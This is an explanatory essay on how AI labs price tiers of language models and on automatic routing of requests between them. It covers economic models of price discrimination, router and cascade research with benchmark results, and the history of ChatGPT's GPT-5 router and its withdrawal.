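In an invented example, one software firm would pay $1.00 for a task done by a lab's best model and $0.30 for the same task on its small model. Four students would each pay $0.20 for the best model and $0.10 for the small one. The lab spends $0.10 to serve a task on the best model and $0.01 on the small one. If it sells only the best model, it does best to charge $1.00 and serve only the firm, for a profit of $0.90. If it also sells the small model at $0.10, the students buy it. But the firm could now switch to the small model and get $0.30 of value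 for $0.10, so the lab has to cut the best model's price to $0.80 to stop it from switching. The lab's profit still rises to $1.06, with $0.70 from the firm and $0.36 from the students.

In theory, a monopolist can earn more by making its cheap product worse. If the lab degrades the small model so that it is worth $0.12 to the firm and $0.08 to each student, the firm has less reason to switch to it. The lab can then charge $0.96 for the best model and earn $1.14 in total.

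Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, extend this to a buyer with many different tasks. Accuracy on each task rises with the tokens spent on it, at a diminishing rate, and only the buyer knows what accuracy is worth. In general the seller's problem is intractable, because each buyer has a whole list of private values. Under a standard assumption about how tokens turn into accuracy, the list collapses into one number. If a buyer has s tasks worth w each, that number is

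θ = w × s^(1 − α − β)

where α and β measure how strongly accuracy responds to input and output tokens. A buyer with a few valuable tasks can have the same θ as one with many ordinary tasks, and it is efficient for both to use the same total number of tokens.

In the simplest version the seller then treats each buyer as if the buyer's value were

w − (1 − F(w)) / f(w)

where F(w) is the share of buyers with values up to w and f(w) is how common the value w is. The subtracted term is the cost of tempting richer buyers to trade down. For the buyer with the highest value it is zero, so that buyer gets the efficient quality. Everyone below gets less, and a buyer for whom the result is negative gets no offer.

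The best contracts in this model resemble subscriptions, with a fixed fee and a price per token. *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), a later paper by the same economists, derives plans in which customers commit to a budget and spend it as they like. In *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a Toulouse School of Economics interview, Smolin points to Anthropic's subscriptions, which cost $20 to $200 a month and give users the same family of models with different usage allowances.

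The theory fits the price lists for developers less well. Developers pay a flat rate per token with no fixed fee, which Smolin reads as a sign that the labs are putting growth ahead of profit. If so, the price gap between Astra and Luna may come mostly from what the two models cost to run rather than from sorting customers. Both explanations predict a range of models, but they differ on whether profit margins are higher on the top models, and the labs don't publish their margins.

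The evidence about customers is better. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) analysed usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, and on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while role-play and translation ran on much weaker ones. Such varied demand makes a range of models profitable. But the paper found little matching of models to tasks within individual firms. In any month more than half the firms used only one model, and most of those that used several put over 90% of their usage on one. Customers chose a tier, roughly as Mussa and Rosen would expect, and stayed there. The data end in 2025, before today's price gaps, so firms may mix models more now.

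Competition limits how much a lab can degrade its cheap tier. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability. Smolin expects customers with the least at stake to switch to open models, and labs to respond by cutting prices for those in the middle. OpenAI's July price cuts fit this prediction only loosely, because they were far deeper for Luna than for the mid-range Terra.

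When a lab is short of chips, the real cost of serving a request is what the lab could have earned by using the same chips for something else. Suppose an Astra request takes 40 times as much chip time as a Luna request. At 80 times the price, Astra then earns twice as much per hour of chip time, and the lab should sell Luna only on chips that Astra's customers leave idle. If an Astra request takes 160 times as much chip time, Luna earns twice as much per hour. Outsiders don't know how much more chip time Astra actually takes.

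This also makes big price cuts at the bottom of the range risky. Demirer and colleagues estimated that usage rises by slightly more than 1% when the price falls by 1%. They studied small daily price differences, so applying their estimate to a cut as large as Luna's 80% is a big stretch. If it did hold, OpenAI would have to serve about five times as many tokens for roughly the same revenue. Such a cut makes sense only if OpenAI has spare chips, its cost per token falls steeply, or it strongly wants to keep customers away from rivals.

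Every extra model also adds costs. The lab has to train and test it, keep its weights loaded on some chips, and hold spare capacity for busy periods. Suppose a lab needs 1,000 chips on average to meet demand, that this number typically varies by 100, and that the lab keeps twice that variation in reserve. With one model, it needs 1,200 chips. With four equally popular models whose demand varies independently, each model uses 250 chips on average and varies by 50, so the lab needs 350 for each, or 1,400 in total. Labs can reduce the waste by moving chips between models or selling idle time cheaply for batch jobs. Still, the cost of splitting capacity is a reason to expect a handful of tiers rather than dozens.

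### When the lab chooses the model

In the cases so far, the customer pays for each token and chooses the model. A subscriber pays a fixed fee, and if the lab's router picks the model, every request it sends to a cheaper model saves the lab money without losing any revenue. In *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, Mahmood (2026) asks when this works against the user.

The setup is a game between one lab and one user. The lab has a standard model and a reasoning model, which is slower, costs more to run and succeeds more often. The lab moves first, choosing which model gets the task and how likely it is to pass the task to the reasoning model if the standard model fails. The user sees this policy and decides whether to try again after a failure or give up. The user gains a fixed value from success and loses time on every attempt. The lab pays for each attempt and incurs a penalty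 if the user gives up, because such users may cancel.

Whether a user keeps trying after a failure depends on each model's net value to them, which is the value of success times the chance of success, minus the loss from the delay. If the net value is positive for both models, the user keeps trying, and the lab should use the model with the lower cost per success (cost per attempt divided by chance of success). If it is negative for both, the user leaves after the first failure, and the lab uses the reasoning model only if the penalty for losing the user is large enough. Passing tasks from the standard model to the reasoning model is worthwhile only in some of the cases where the net value is positive for one model and negative for the other. For example, if only the reasoning model is worth the wait, the lab may start with the standard model and escalate just often enough to stop the user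 from leaving.

The model that is cheaper for the lab can be worse for the user. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard model costs the lab $0.04 per attempt, takes the user 30 seconds and succeeds half the time, while the reasoning model costs $0.16, takes 45 seconds and succeeds nine times out of ten. A user who retries until the answer is correct needs 60 seconds on average with the standard model and 50 with the reasoning model. The lab pays $0.08 on average with the standard model and $0.18 with the reasoning model, so it picks the standard one. It saves about ten cents, but the user loses ten seconds, worth about 17 cents at $60 an hour.

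In the worst case, the lab saves money by slowing its models down on purpose. Mahmood proves that this can happen whenever the penalty for an abandoned task is less than the lower of the two costs per success, here $0.08. If a cancelled subscription costs the lab $240, the penalty is below $0.08 when fewer than one in 3,000 abandoned tasks leads to a cancellation. Mahmood shows only that this incentive can exist, and offers no evidence that any lab has acted on it.

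The finding that cascades rarely help differs from the 99% limit calculated above because it rests on different assumptions. In Mahmood's game, every attempt has the same chance of success, however many have already failed. In practice, a failure often means that the task is hard, which is a good reason to pass it to a stronger model. The user in Mahmood's game also checks the answers and loses time on each failed attempt, whereas the 99% limit assumes that checking is free. The finding therefore applies best to subscribers who judge the answers themselves, and is weak evidence about a company running code against tests.

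The game also assumes that users know how often the router escalates, which real users don't. It leaves out rival labs that users could switch to and any price per request. Under per-token billing, the incentive could even reverse, because the customer would pay for every retry and a lab with a healthy margin would earn more from the expensive model.

One of Mahmood's remedies is to let users opt out of routing and pick the model themselves. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) analyzes a similar game in which the lab sets a price per token and a default amount of thinking, and the user can accept the default, change it or leave. In this game, the default affects the outcome only if users value the convenience of not having to choose. Otherwise they get the amount of thinking that suits them best. Most people probably do value that convenience, which is why labs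 build automatic selection, so the option to choose mainly protects the users who bother to use it.

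## How well can software tell hard tasks from easy ones?

Software can only roughly tell whether a task is easy or hard before a model has tried it. It can do better after an attempt if it has a reliable way to check the answer. The savings in the previous section were based on an assumed rate of mistakes, which depends on how well the software tells easy tasks from hard ones.

A router can make accurate estimates and still save little money. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that answers 90% of requests correctly, an expensive one that answers 99% correctly, and a router that can't tell easy requests from hard ones. The router gives the cheap model a 90% chance on every request, which is correct on average. But to get 98% of answers right overall, it has to send 89% of requests to the expensive model. If that model costs 25 times as much, routing saves only 11% compared with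 using it for everything. To save more at the same accuracy, the router has to identify which requests the cheap model will get right.

### Five ways to choose a model

Much of the research goes back to two papers. One of them, *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), describes a cascade in which a small language model, trained for the task, scores each answer. The system returns any answer that scores above a threshold and otherwise sends the request to the next model. An optimiser chooses the order of the models and the threshold for each, aiming for the best accuracy within a budget. Chen and colleagues reported matching the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost. On a test that used news headlines, the saving was 80%.

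*RouteLLM* (2024) introduced routers that learn from which model won past comparisons. According to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), the training data were 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and 120,000 synthetic examples. Training adjusts the router to give the recorded winners the highest possible probability. For a new request, the router estimates the chance that the strong model would win and uses that model if the chance exceeds a threshold.

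The best of these routers, choosing between GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one, cut costs by 73% on a test of conversation, but by only 33% on school maths and 29% on a broad exam. Those savings are for a router set to recover only half the gap in quality between the two models.

A router can instead predict each model's chance of success separately, which works for any number of models. Training minimises the difference between predicted and actual results. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, express the choice as picking the model with the highest value of

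U = (1 − λ) × p − λ × c

where p is the predicted chance of a correct answer, c is the cost as a fraction of the most expensive model's cost, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much cost matters.

Predicting each model's chance of success on a request works better than giving the request a difficulty score. Suppose a stronger model would raise the chance of success from 79% to 80% on one request, and from 81% to 100% on another. If software upgrades only requests where the weaker model's chance is below 80%, the user pays more for almost no gain on the first request and misses the large gain on the second.

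The training labels can also mislead. If a small model succeeds on a request 60% of the time and a middling one 90% of the time, a single trial of each will suggest that the small model is good enough 60% of the time. Routing mistakes also reduce quality more when the models differ more in ability. When Hybrid LLM, a 2024 router of this type, sent 40% of requests to the smaller of two models, its quality score did not fall for two Llama models of similar ability but fell by 10.3% for a more widely separated pair. The model ranges of December 2026, with their 80-fold price differences, may be harder to route across than the pairs in these early papers.

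Nearest-neighbour lookup can use the same formula without training a predictor. It finds the stored requests most similar to the new one and counts how often each model answered them correctly.

Routers can also learn from live feedback. Researchers usually treat this as a contextual bandit problem, in which the router picks a model for each request and gets feedback only on that model. *OrcaRouter* (2026) combines answer quality, cost and operational penalties into one reward, and maximises the total over time. The router in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) minimises cost while keeping user satisfaction above a set level. In *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025), users choose between two models' answers, and the router minimises regret, the total shortfall compared with picking the best model every time. Such routers have to try models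 that don't look best in order to correct wrong estimates. Epsilon-greedy, one of the standard methods listed in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), does this by making some choices at random.

### One question, step by step

Elbakoury and colleagues give "Is this contract valid?" as an example of a four-word question that may need legal expertise. With invented results for the models, a nearest-neighbour router would handle it like this:

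1. An embedding model turns the question into a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The router finds the ten stored questions whose lists are closest. It already knows which models answered those questions correctly.
3. It counts the correct answers. GPT-6 Luna got 8 of the ten right, GPT-6.2 Sol 9 and GPT-6.2 Astra all 10.
4. It calculates U for each model and picks the highest.

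The table assumes 600 tokens of input and 400 of output, at December 2026 prices.

| Model | p | Cost | c | U at λ = 0.1 | U at λ = 0.2 | U at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0.8 | $0.00026 | 0.0125 | 0.719 | 0.638 | **0.394** |
| Sol | 0.9 | $0.0052 | 0.25 | 0.785 | **0.670** | 0.325 |
| Astra | 1.0 | $0.0208 | 1 | **0.800** | 0.600 | 0 |

Choosing λ sets a price on a correct answer. At 0.5 the price is about 2 cents and the router picks Luna; at 0.2 it is about 8 cents and the router picks Sol; at 0.1 it is about 19 cents and the router picks Astra. If a wrong answer wastes a minute of someone's time at $60 an hour, λ should be about 0.02, which also selects Astra.

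The arithmetic is easy, but the ten stored questions may not be as hard as the new one. They might be about whether a spoken agreement is binding, while this customer has a sixty-page lease with two clauses that contradict each other. Similar wording is a much better sign that two questions share a topic than that they take the same amount of work. *VDAR-Router* (2026) tries to fix this by having a model first describe what makes the question difficult, then looking up questions with similar descriptions. This adds delay, and it works only if the description is right.

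### How far routers fall short of a perfect one

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods on the same questions. It used one pool of 20 small open models with about seven billion weights each, and another of 13 flagship models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The small models answered questions from 15 datasets and the flagships from 10, covering subjects such as maths, code and general knowledge. The routers learned from 70% of the questions and were tested on the rest, over five random splits.

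For comparison, they used a perfect router, which looks up the results in advance and picks the cheapest model that answered the question correctly. The table shows average accuracy.

| | 20 small models | 13 flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| Best single model | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% | 68.6% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Perfect router | 91.6% | 85.7% |

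The best routers beat the best single model by three or four points but fell 17 to 20 points short of the perfect router. In the flagship pool, the perfect router cost $23, compared with $126 for sending everything to GPT-5. The best real router cut costs by up to 31.7% while matching GPT-5's accuracy.

Elaborate routers did not reliably beat simple ones. Avengers, which requires no neural network training, had the best result in the small pool, at 71.94%. It sorts questions into 64 groups by similarity and uses whichever models did best on each group. A router with about 14 billion trainable weights scored 71.88%.

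The founding methods did worse in the flagship pool, where Li and colleagues had them choose between GPT-5 and a much cheaper Qwen model. *FrugalGPT*'s cascade cost less than half as much as GPT-5 alone but was six points less accurate. *RouteLLM*'s router was nearly two points more accurate than GPT-5 and cost 11% less. OpenRouter's automatic router averaged 49.7% on the nine datasets it could attempt, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5 alone.

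The best routers scored about as well as using the best model for each dataset. They have probably learned mostly to recognise the subject, such as maths or code, rather than the difficulty of a particular question. On questions that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly, Avengers picked one of those models only about a quarter of the time.

Lu and colleagues found the same limit when they tested 21 routers on five benchmarks. The best routers fell 10 to 30 points short of a perfect router, and the top five were within about a fifth of a point of each other on average. Nearest-neighbour lookup was in the top two on every benchmark. When one model was right and another wrong, the lookup ranked the right one higher 67% to 89% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 50% for random guessing. Knowing which models are generally better would account for part of that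 difference.

More training data barely helped. Lu and colleagues enlarged one training set from 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a bigger embedding model and trained all the router's parts together. Accuracy rose by 1.24 points on average and was still 13 points below the perfect router's. Plain nearest-neighbour lookup did equally well with the same extra data.

The perfect router is a somewhat unfair comparison because it benefits from lucky guesses. On GPQA, a science exam with four options per question, the best small model scored 59% and the perfect router 97%. But if 20 models guessed at random, 99.7% of the questions would get at least one correct answer. Lu and colleagues tested for luck by asking each model ten times and taking the majority result, and about 93% of the gap remained. This method removes much of the variation between attempts, but a model could still consistently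 pick the right option for a bad reason.

In tests outside text models, the share of apparent differences between models that is real varies a lot. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained the same image-and-text model five times from different random starting points. Chance could reproduce about 85% of the perfect router's apparent advantage, as one would expect from near-identical models. For video generators, *VidRouteBench* (2026) found that 47% of the gap was repeatable, but it found almost no predictable specialisation among twelve closed models on a separate benchmark. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) notes that even a real gap may be impossible to exploit with any rule that must choose a model before seeing an answer.

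### Why routers keep choosing the expensive model

*When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) studied routers that take a spending limit for each request and choose the model with the best predicted result within that limit. On a benchmark with 11 models, several routers sent nearly every request to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive, once the limit was high enough. A perfect router would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of requests. On 95% of requests, at least two models at different prices did equally well (or equally badly).

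If the prediction errors are random, the expensive model should win about half of these ties, and it won 50% in a simulation by Lai and colleagues. When they added a small bonus for each model's average ability, the expensive model won 68% to 79% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Giving the same bonuses to randomly chosen models brought the figure back to about 50%.

They then split the scores of real routers into each model's average over all requests and a remainder specific to the request. With the averages alone, three common types of router chose the expensive model 93% to 99% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% with the remainder alone. In a tie, these routers mostly applied the general rule that GPT-4 is better.

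That is not always a mistake. Ties can be identified only in hindsight, and as the previous section showed, the stronger model is often worth its price when a person relies on the answer.

Lai and colleagues also built a router that learns to choose the better model when quality differs and the cheaper one when it doesn't. It matched the strongest model's quality for 5% to 22% less than always using that model, depending on the benchmark. Several older routers never reached that quality at any price. Most of the improvement came from better comparisons between models. Choosing the cheaper model in a tie added only 0.2 to 1.5 points to the saving.

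### Tenfold savings on paper, twofold in a test

Elbakoury and colleagues make the optimistic case, claiming an order-of-magnitude cost reduction in their title. They get this figure by modelling a business with two million requests a month, using invented prices. They assume that the small tier can handle 90% of the requests, the middle tier 8% and the top tier 2%. Sending everything to the top tier would cost $30,000 a month, compared with $2,772 using a router and $3,066 using a cascade. The router and cascade figures include the cost of choosing a tier, but nobody tested whether real software could achieve that split with acceptable answers.

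The result also depends on the assumptions. If the hardest requests are three times as long as the rest, the router's saving drops from 10.8-fold to 7.9-fold. If the cascade needs a mid-tier model to judge the answers because no simple automatic check is good enough, its saving drops from 9.8-fold to 1.9-fold.

A cascade tested on 1,319 school maths problems cost 54% less than GPT-6.1 Sol alone, a 2.19-fold saving. GPT-6 Luna answered first, a second call to Luna rated its confidence in the answer, and Sol took the doubtful cases. The cascade got 97.95% right and Sol alone got 97.88%, so the quality was practically the same. The test favoured cascades because the problems were easy for both models. The saving would have looked like 63% if the cost of the confidence check had been left out.

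Elbakoury and colleagues also report two tests of learned routers, neither of which showed a benefit. On 2,500 new maths questions, a router got 96.28% right, while choosing models at random at the same cost got 96.32%. In the other, which used three small Qwen models, no router met the required quality, so the system sent everything to the largest model. The measured saving therefore came from checking answers, not from predicting difficulty.

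### What the request does not reveal

A request's length is a poor guide to how much work it needs. Extracting every email address from a long document is easy, while the contract question is short and may be hard. *Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs* (2026) tested prompt length as a predictor of difficulty for models that fill in a block of text gradually instead of writing it one token at a time. Length explained 15% of the variation. Three signals from the first step of generation, including the model's average confidence, each explained 2% or less. Early signals may be more useful in ordinary models. In the agent study by Bai and colleagues, even experts' estimates of how long a task would take did not reliably predict how many tokens it used.

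A model's internal activity before it starts answering gives a better signal, but one that weakens as the model thinks for longer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) measured how often a prediction from this activity ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong. With more reasoning, this figure fell from 78% to 64%, while the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to correct early mistakes or make new ones, and neither is visible in its initial activity. This makes the signal less useful for routing questions between today's reasoning models.

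Routers also go out of date. OpenAI sold at least three versions of Sol between June and December 2026, and a record of what one version got right is only a rough guide to what the next will get right. A price change can move the best cutoff even if the models stay the same. *RouteLLM*'s routers worked on new pairs of models without retraining, but less well when the new pair's strengths differed from the old pair's.

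Updating the records is affordable for short questions. Running all 302,000 of Lu and colleagues' training questions through Astra would cost about $6,300 at the request size used above. The same number of programming jobs, at $79 each, would cost about $24 million. A router is therefore likely to have the least data on the jobs with the most money at stake.

Routers can use live feedback to keep up, and *OrcaRouter* lets operators add and remove models while it runs. But if a router rarely sends a certain type of request to a new model, it collects little evidence of how well the model handles that type, which reinforces the router's early mistakes. Tests of this approach are also somewhat artificial. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026), for example, simulates live use with fixed benchmarks, which may miss changes in what users ask.

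### Checking after the attempt

Software that waits for a model's answer before deciding whether to try another has information that the request doesn't contain. Suppose two models are each right half the time, independently of each other. A router that can't tell the requests apart will be right half the time, however it divides them. A cascade with a perfect checker will be right 75% of the time, because the second model solves half of the requests that the first one failed.

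Real checkers are far from perfect, and a cheap model can be confidently wrong. In one of Elbakoury and colleagues' tests, a paid checker accepted some answers with a confidence of at least 90 out of 100, and 81% of those were wrong. A plain program that compared answers with the source text accepted only 27% of first attempts, but all of those were right. The cascade built on that program scored 77% and cost 12% more than the largest model alone, which scored 67%. But the check has to test the right thing. A program that only confirms that an invoice total is a number will accept a wrong total.

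Without such a program, cascades often rely on the cheap model's confidence, with mixed results. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested this on scoring decisions in education. Cascades cost 76% less than the large model alone for Claude, 49% less for GPT and 81% less for Gemini. The Gemini cascade scored measurably worse than the large Gemini model, because the small model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

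In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a cheap verifier called Jev checked claims against source documents and passed the ones it was unsure about to Astra. This cascade cost $2.92 per thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for Astra alone, at about the same accuracy. But passing on the same share of claims at random did equally well for $2.81. Jev must have been about as accurate as Astra, so using its confidence to choose which claims to pass on helped little. The cascade may also have made worse mistakes, since it approved 19% of the unsupported claims and Astra alone approved 14%, though that difference could be chance.

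Low confidence is useful for escalation only if it marks questions that the model gets wrong and a stronger one gets right. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) shows that the advantage of using confidence scores over escalating at random shrinks as the scores come to reflect difficulty that all the models share. The questions a model is least sure of are therefore often the wrong ones to pass on, because the stronger model fails them too. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found the largest gains on questions of medium difficulty. Passing on only moderately uncertain questions raised the accuracy of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, to 76.4%, compared with 72.1% for random escalation. The test had only 280 questions, so the difference was about 12 answers.

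Lu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a model starts the task and the software routes it based on that partial work. This could suit long jobs especially, since the first few steps are a small part of the whole.

None of these methods protects a small group of users whose requests the cheap model handles badly. A cheap model could answer 99% of all requests correctly but fail every question about one dangerous drug interaction, and a router with a 99% target could still send everything to it. Many operators therefore add fixed rules that send medical, legal and security questions to the strongest model, however easy they look.

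## What happened when AI assistants chose the model for the user?

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a router that chose models automatically for ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, probably the largest test of this approach so far. It withdrew the router from free users after four months and ended automatic switching for individual subscribers after thirteen. The reported reasons for the first withdrawal were slow answers and high costs, not errors in judging which questions were hard.

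### How the GPT-5 router worked

ChatGPT used the single name GPT-5 for a fast model that answered most questions and a slower reasoning model that answered hard ones. According to the GPT-5 system card, a router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needed tools, and what the user explicitly asked for. Typing "think hard about this" counted as asking for the reasoning model. Users who reached their usage limit got a mini version of each model. OpenAI already planned to merge these models into one.

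OpenAI kept training the router after launch on when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether the answers were measurably correct. These signals can conflict, and switches are ambiguous. A user who switches from the reasoning model to the fast one may have found the question easy, or may just have got tired of waiting. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, only paid plans had the model picker at launch, so the switching data came from an unrepresentative group. OpenAI did not say how much each signal counted or how often the router chose badly.

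### A bad first week

GPT-5's router malfunctioned on launch day, according to AiNews' *Sam Altman Addresses GPT-5 Rollout Issues, Brings Back GPT-4o for Users*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promoted the router as a replacement for a list of models that he called a "very confusing mess". But *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that many users resented losing control and some suspected OpenAI of trying to deceive them. Many had assumed that GPT-5 was one new model. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whose lab studies routing, suspected that ChatGPT sometimes sent parts of one question to different models and joined the answers, which would explain small contradictions, but nobody outside OpenAI could confirm this.

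Within five days OpenAI had said it fixed the routing, raised usage limits and brought back a picker with three GPT-5 options: Auto, Fast and Thinking. Altman expected most people to want Auto, according to Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again*. Paying users also got back GPT-4o, the previous default model.

The backlash is weaker evidence against routing than it looks, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It removed GPT-4o the same day, and some people had been using that model as a therapist, friend or romantic partner. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset because GPT-5 wasn't noticeably better than GPT-4. In *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, Blake (2026) reported that users also complained in November 2026, when OpenAI set that date. Subscribers had no router by then. People seem to dislike losing a familiar model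 however the company picks the replacement.

### A router that raised costs

ChatGPT's router increased the use of expensive models, although routing is usually sold as a way to save money. Three days after launch, Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) took these figures to show how few people had ever used the old model picker to upgrade from GPT-4o.

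In the example by Elbakoury and colleagues, routing saved money because the business would otherwise have sent every request to its best model. Most ChatGPT users had never switched from the fast model, so a router could do little except send some of their questions to a more capable one. OpenAI did save money with the mini models, but ChatGPT switched to those when a user hit a limit, however hard the question was.

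A small shift towards reasoning can raise costs a lot. If a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a quick one, and Altman's shares of users were also shares of requests, the average cost of a free request rose by about half, from 1.09 to 1.63 times that of a quick answer. The average cost of a Plus request nearly doubled, from 1.63 to 3.16 times. The real increase was probably smaller, because a user who got reasoning on one of twenty messages still counted as a reasoning user that day.

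Altman's figures also cover only the first few days, when curiosity about a new product was high. Because Plus subscribers could pick the reasoning model by hand, the router can't account for all of their increase. The figure for free users is better evidence of the router's effect.

### Why free users lost it

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. They would get the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said it did this "to maximize choice". It also told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

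The explanation about choice is not very convincing. Free users could still ask for reasoning, but under the old picker fewer than 1% did so on a given day. For nearly everyone else, the change meant OpenAI always chose the fast model.

WIRED reported a different reason, according to The Decoder's summary. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The Decoder adds that sending more questions to expensive models cost OpenAI money. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that ChatGPT usage had plateaued since the summer and that an October memo had set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That gave OpenAI a strong motive to drop anything that slowed answers down, but it doesn't show that the router caused the plateau. The claim that the router reduced daily users rests on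 one anonymous source.

As in Mahmood's game, users lose time while they wait. They notice the delay immediately, but they may never notice that a quick answer was wrong. A router could therefore improve answers and still do worse on the measure the company cares about. The Decoder argued that OpenAI should have taught users that slower answers are often better.

OpenAI's later changes also suggest that speed was a concern. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company cut the standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 in January 2026 because it saw that users preferred faster responses, and cut it slightly again in February. The January change also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, so subscribers who had asked for more thinking got less of it under the same label for over three weeks, until OpenAI restored the setting.

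### From a router to a slider

OpenAI kept automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers for another nine months but gradually reduced its role. From September 2025, subscribers could set the thinking time themselves. In March 2026 OpenAI moved the automatic option out of the main picker and into a "Configure" menu, where TechRadar found it switched on by default. In June it became a setting that let the fast Instant option switch up to Medium.

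Users could not always see when ChatGPT switched models. According to an OpenAI help page, when Instant passed a question to the Thinking model, ChatGPT might not show any sign of the reasoning if it was brief.

In August 2026 OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider that sets how much thought goes into each answer. GPT-5.6 Sol now handled both quick and slow answers, so moving the slider no longer changed the model. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that more effort should feel like the same model taking more time, without a change of tone. Free and Go users got GPT-5.6 Luna as their default model, along with unlimited text chats and a "Think" button for harder questions.

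On 14 September OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers worldwide. Asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer changes the reasoning level on those plans, according to the October version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The GPT-5 router had treated almost the same words as an instruction.

Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* that subscribers moved to GPT-6 Sol in October and began getting a version of GPT-6.2 Sol, tuned for conversation, in late November. OpenAI's release notes list GPT-6 Luna as the model for free users from 8 October, but its help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna in late November.

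The table shows ordinary chat in ChatGPT in late 2026.

| Plan | Model | Levels the user can choose | Automatic extra thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Luna | Instant, or the Think button | Ended December 2025 |
| Plus | Sol | Instant, Medium, High | Ended September 2026 |
| Pro | Sol, or Astra at the Pro level | Instant to Extra High, and Pro | Ended September 2026 |
| Business | Sol, or Astra at the Pro level | Instant to Extra High, and Pro | Yes, with a setting to control it |

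OpenAI now matches models mostly to what people pay, much as Mussa and Rosen's theory of price menus would predict, and leaves users to match thinking time to the question. A free user with a hard question can make Luna think for longer but can't use Sol, which costs developers 20 times as much per token. A Plus subscriber gets Sol even when asking for a synonym.

Other assistants also leave the choice of model to users. TechRadar compared ChatGPT's spring picker to the one in Google's Gemini, and the Claude app has a menu of models and effort levels.

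### Where software still chooses

Automatic thinking is still available in workplace accounts. ChatGPT Business can add reasoning while Instant is selected, which may use up the customer's reasoning allowance, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. For large organisations on flexible pricing, OpenAI has offered a setting that makes Auto use a smaller reasoning model. This lets the customer's administrator limit the router's spending, which removes part of the conflict of interest in Mahmood's game.

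ChatGPT Voice can also call a stronger model when it needs to search or reason through a harder question. Since September, the user has picked which model it calls and how much effort that model uses.

OpenAI can also change the defaults that people rarely touch. In ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, each preset combines a model with an effort level. In October, some subscribers began to see GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. The change replaced a larger model with a smaller one that thinks for longer, regardless of the task.

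Fallbacks, which switch users to a weaker model when they reach a usage limit, are still common. OpenAI says it automatically switches subscribers on the $200 Pro plan to GPT-5.6 at medium effort when they reach the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro. Earlier in 2026, it left some of its fallback models out of the model picker. Fallbacks ration compute by how much someone has already used, so a user's hardest question of the week may go to the weaker model if they ask it last.

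The claim that software will match each task to a tier currently fails the test set out at the start for ChatGPT's individual users, because OpenAI launched a router and then withdrew it. This may change. GPT-6 can begin answering while it is still thinking, which reduces the waiting that reportedly drove people away. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it might bring automatic switching back for free users when the technology improved, but in late 2026 they still had to press a button to switch.

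### Does the router sort users by commercial value?

Some analysts thought the router had little to do with how difficult a question was. In *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025) argued that OpenAI was preparing to earn money from its 700 million free users. They wrote that once software decides how to answer each question, OpenAI needs to add only one more signal, the question's commercial value.

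They compared two questions. A mini model could answer "Why is the sky blue?" for almost nothing. Someone who asks for the best drunk-driving lawyer nearby may be about to spend thousands of dollars, so ChatGPT could spend $50 on computation to research local lawyers and contact several of them, then take a fee from the one who gets the client. With a hypothetical fee of $1,000, that would pay off if more than one in twenty such questions led to a hire. At December 2026 developer prices, $50 buys 1.25 million output tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra.

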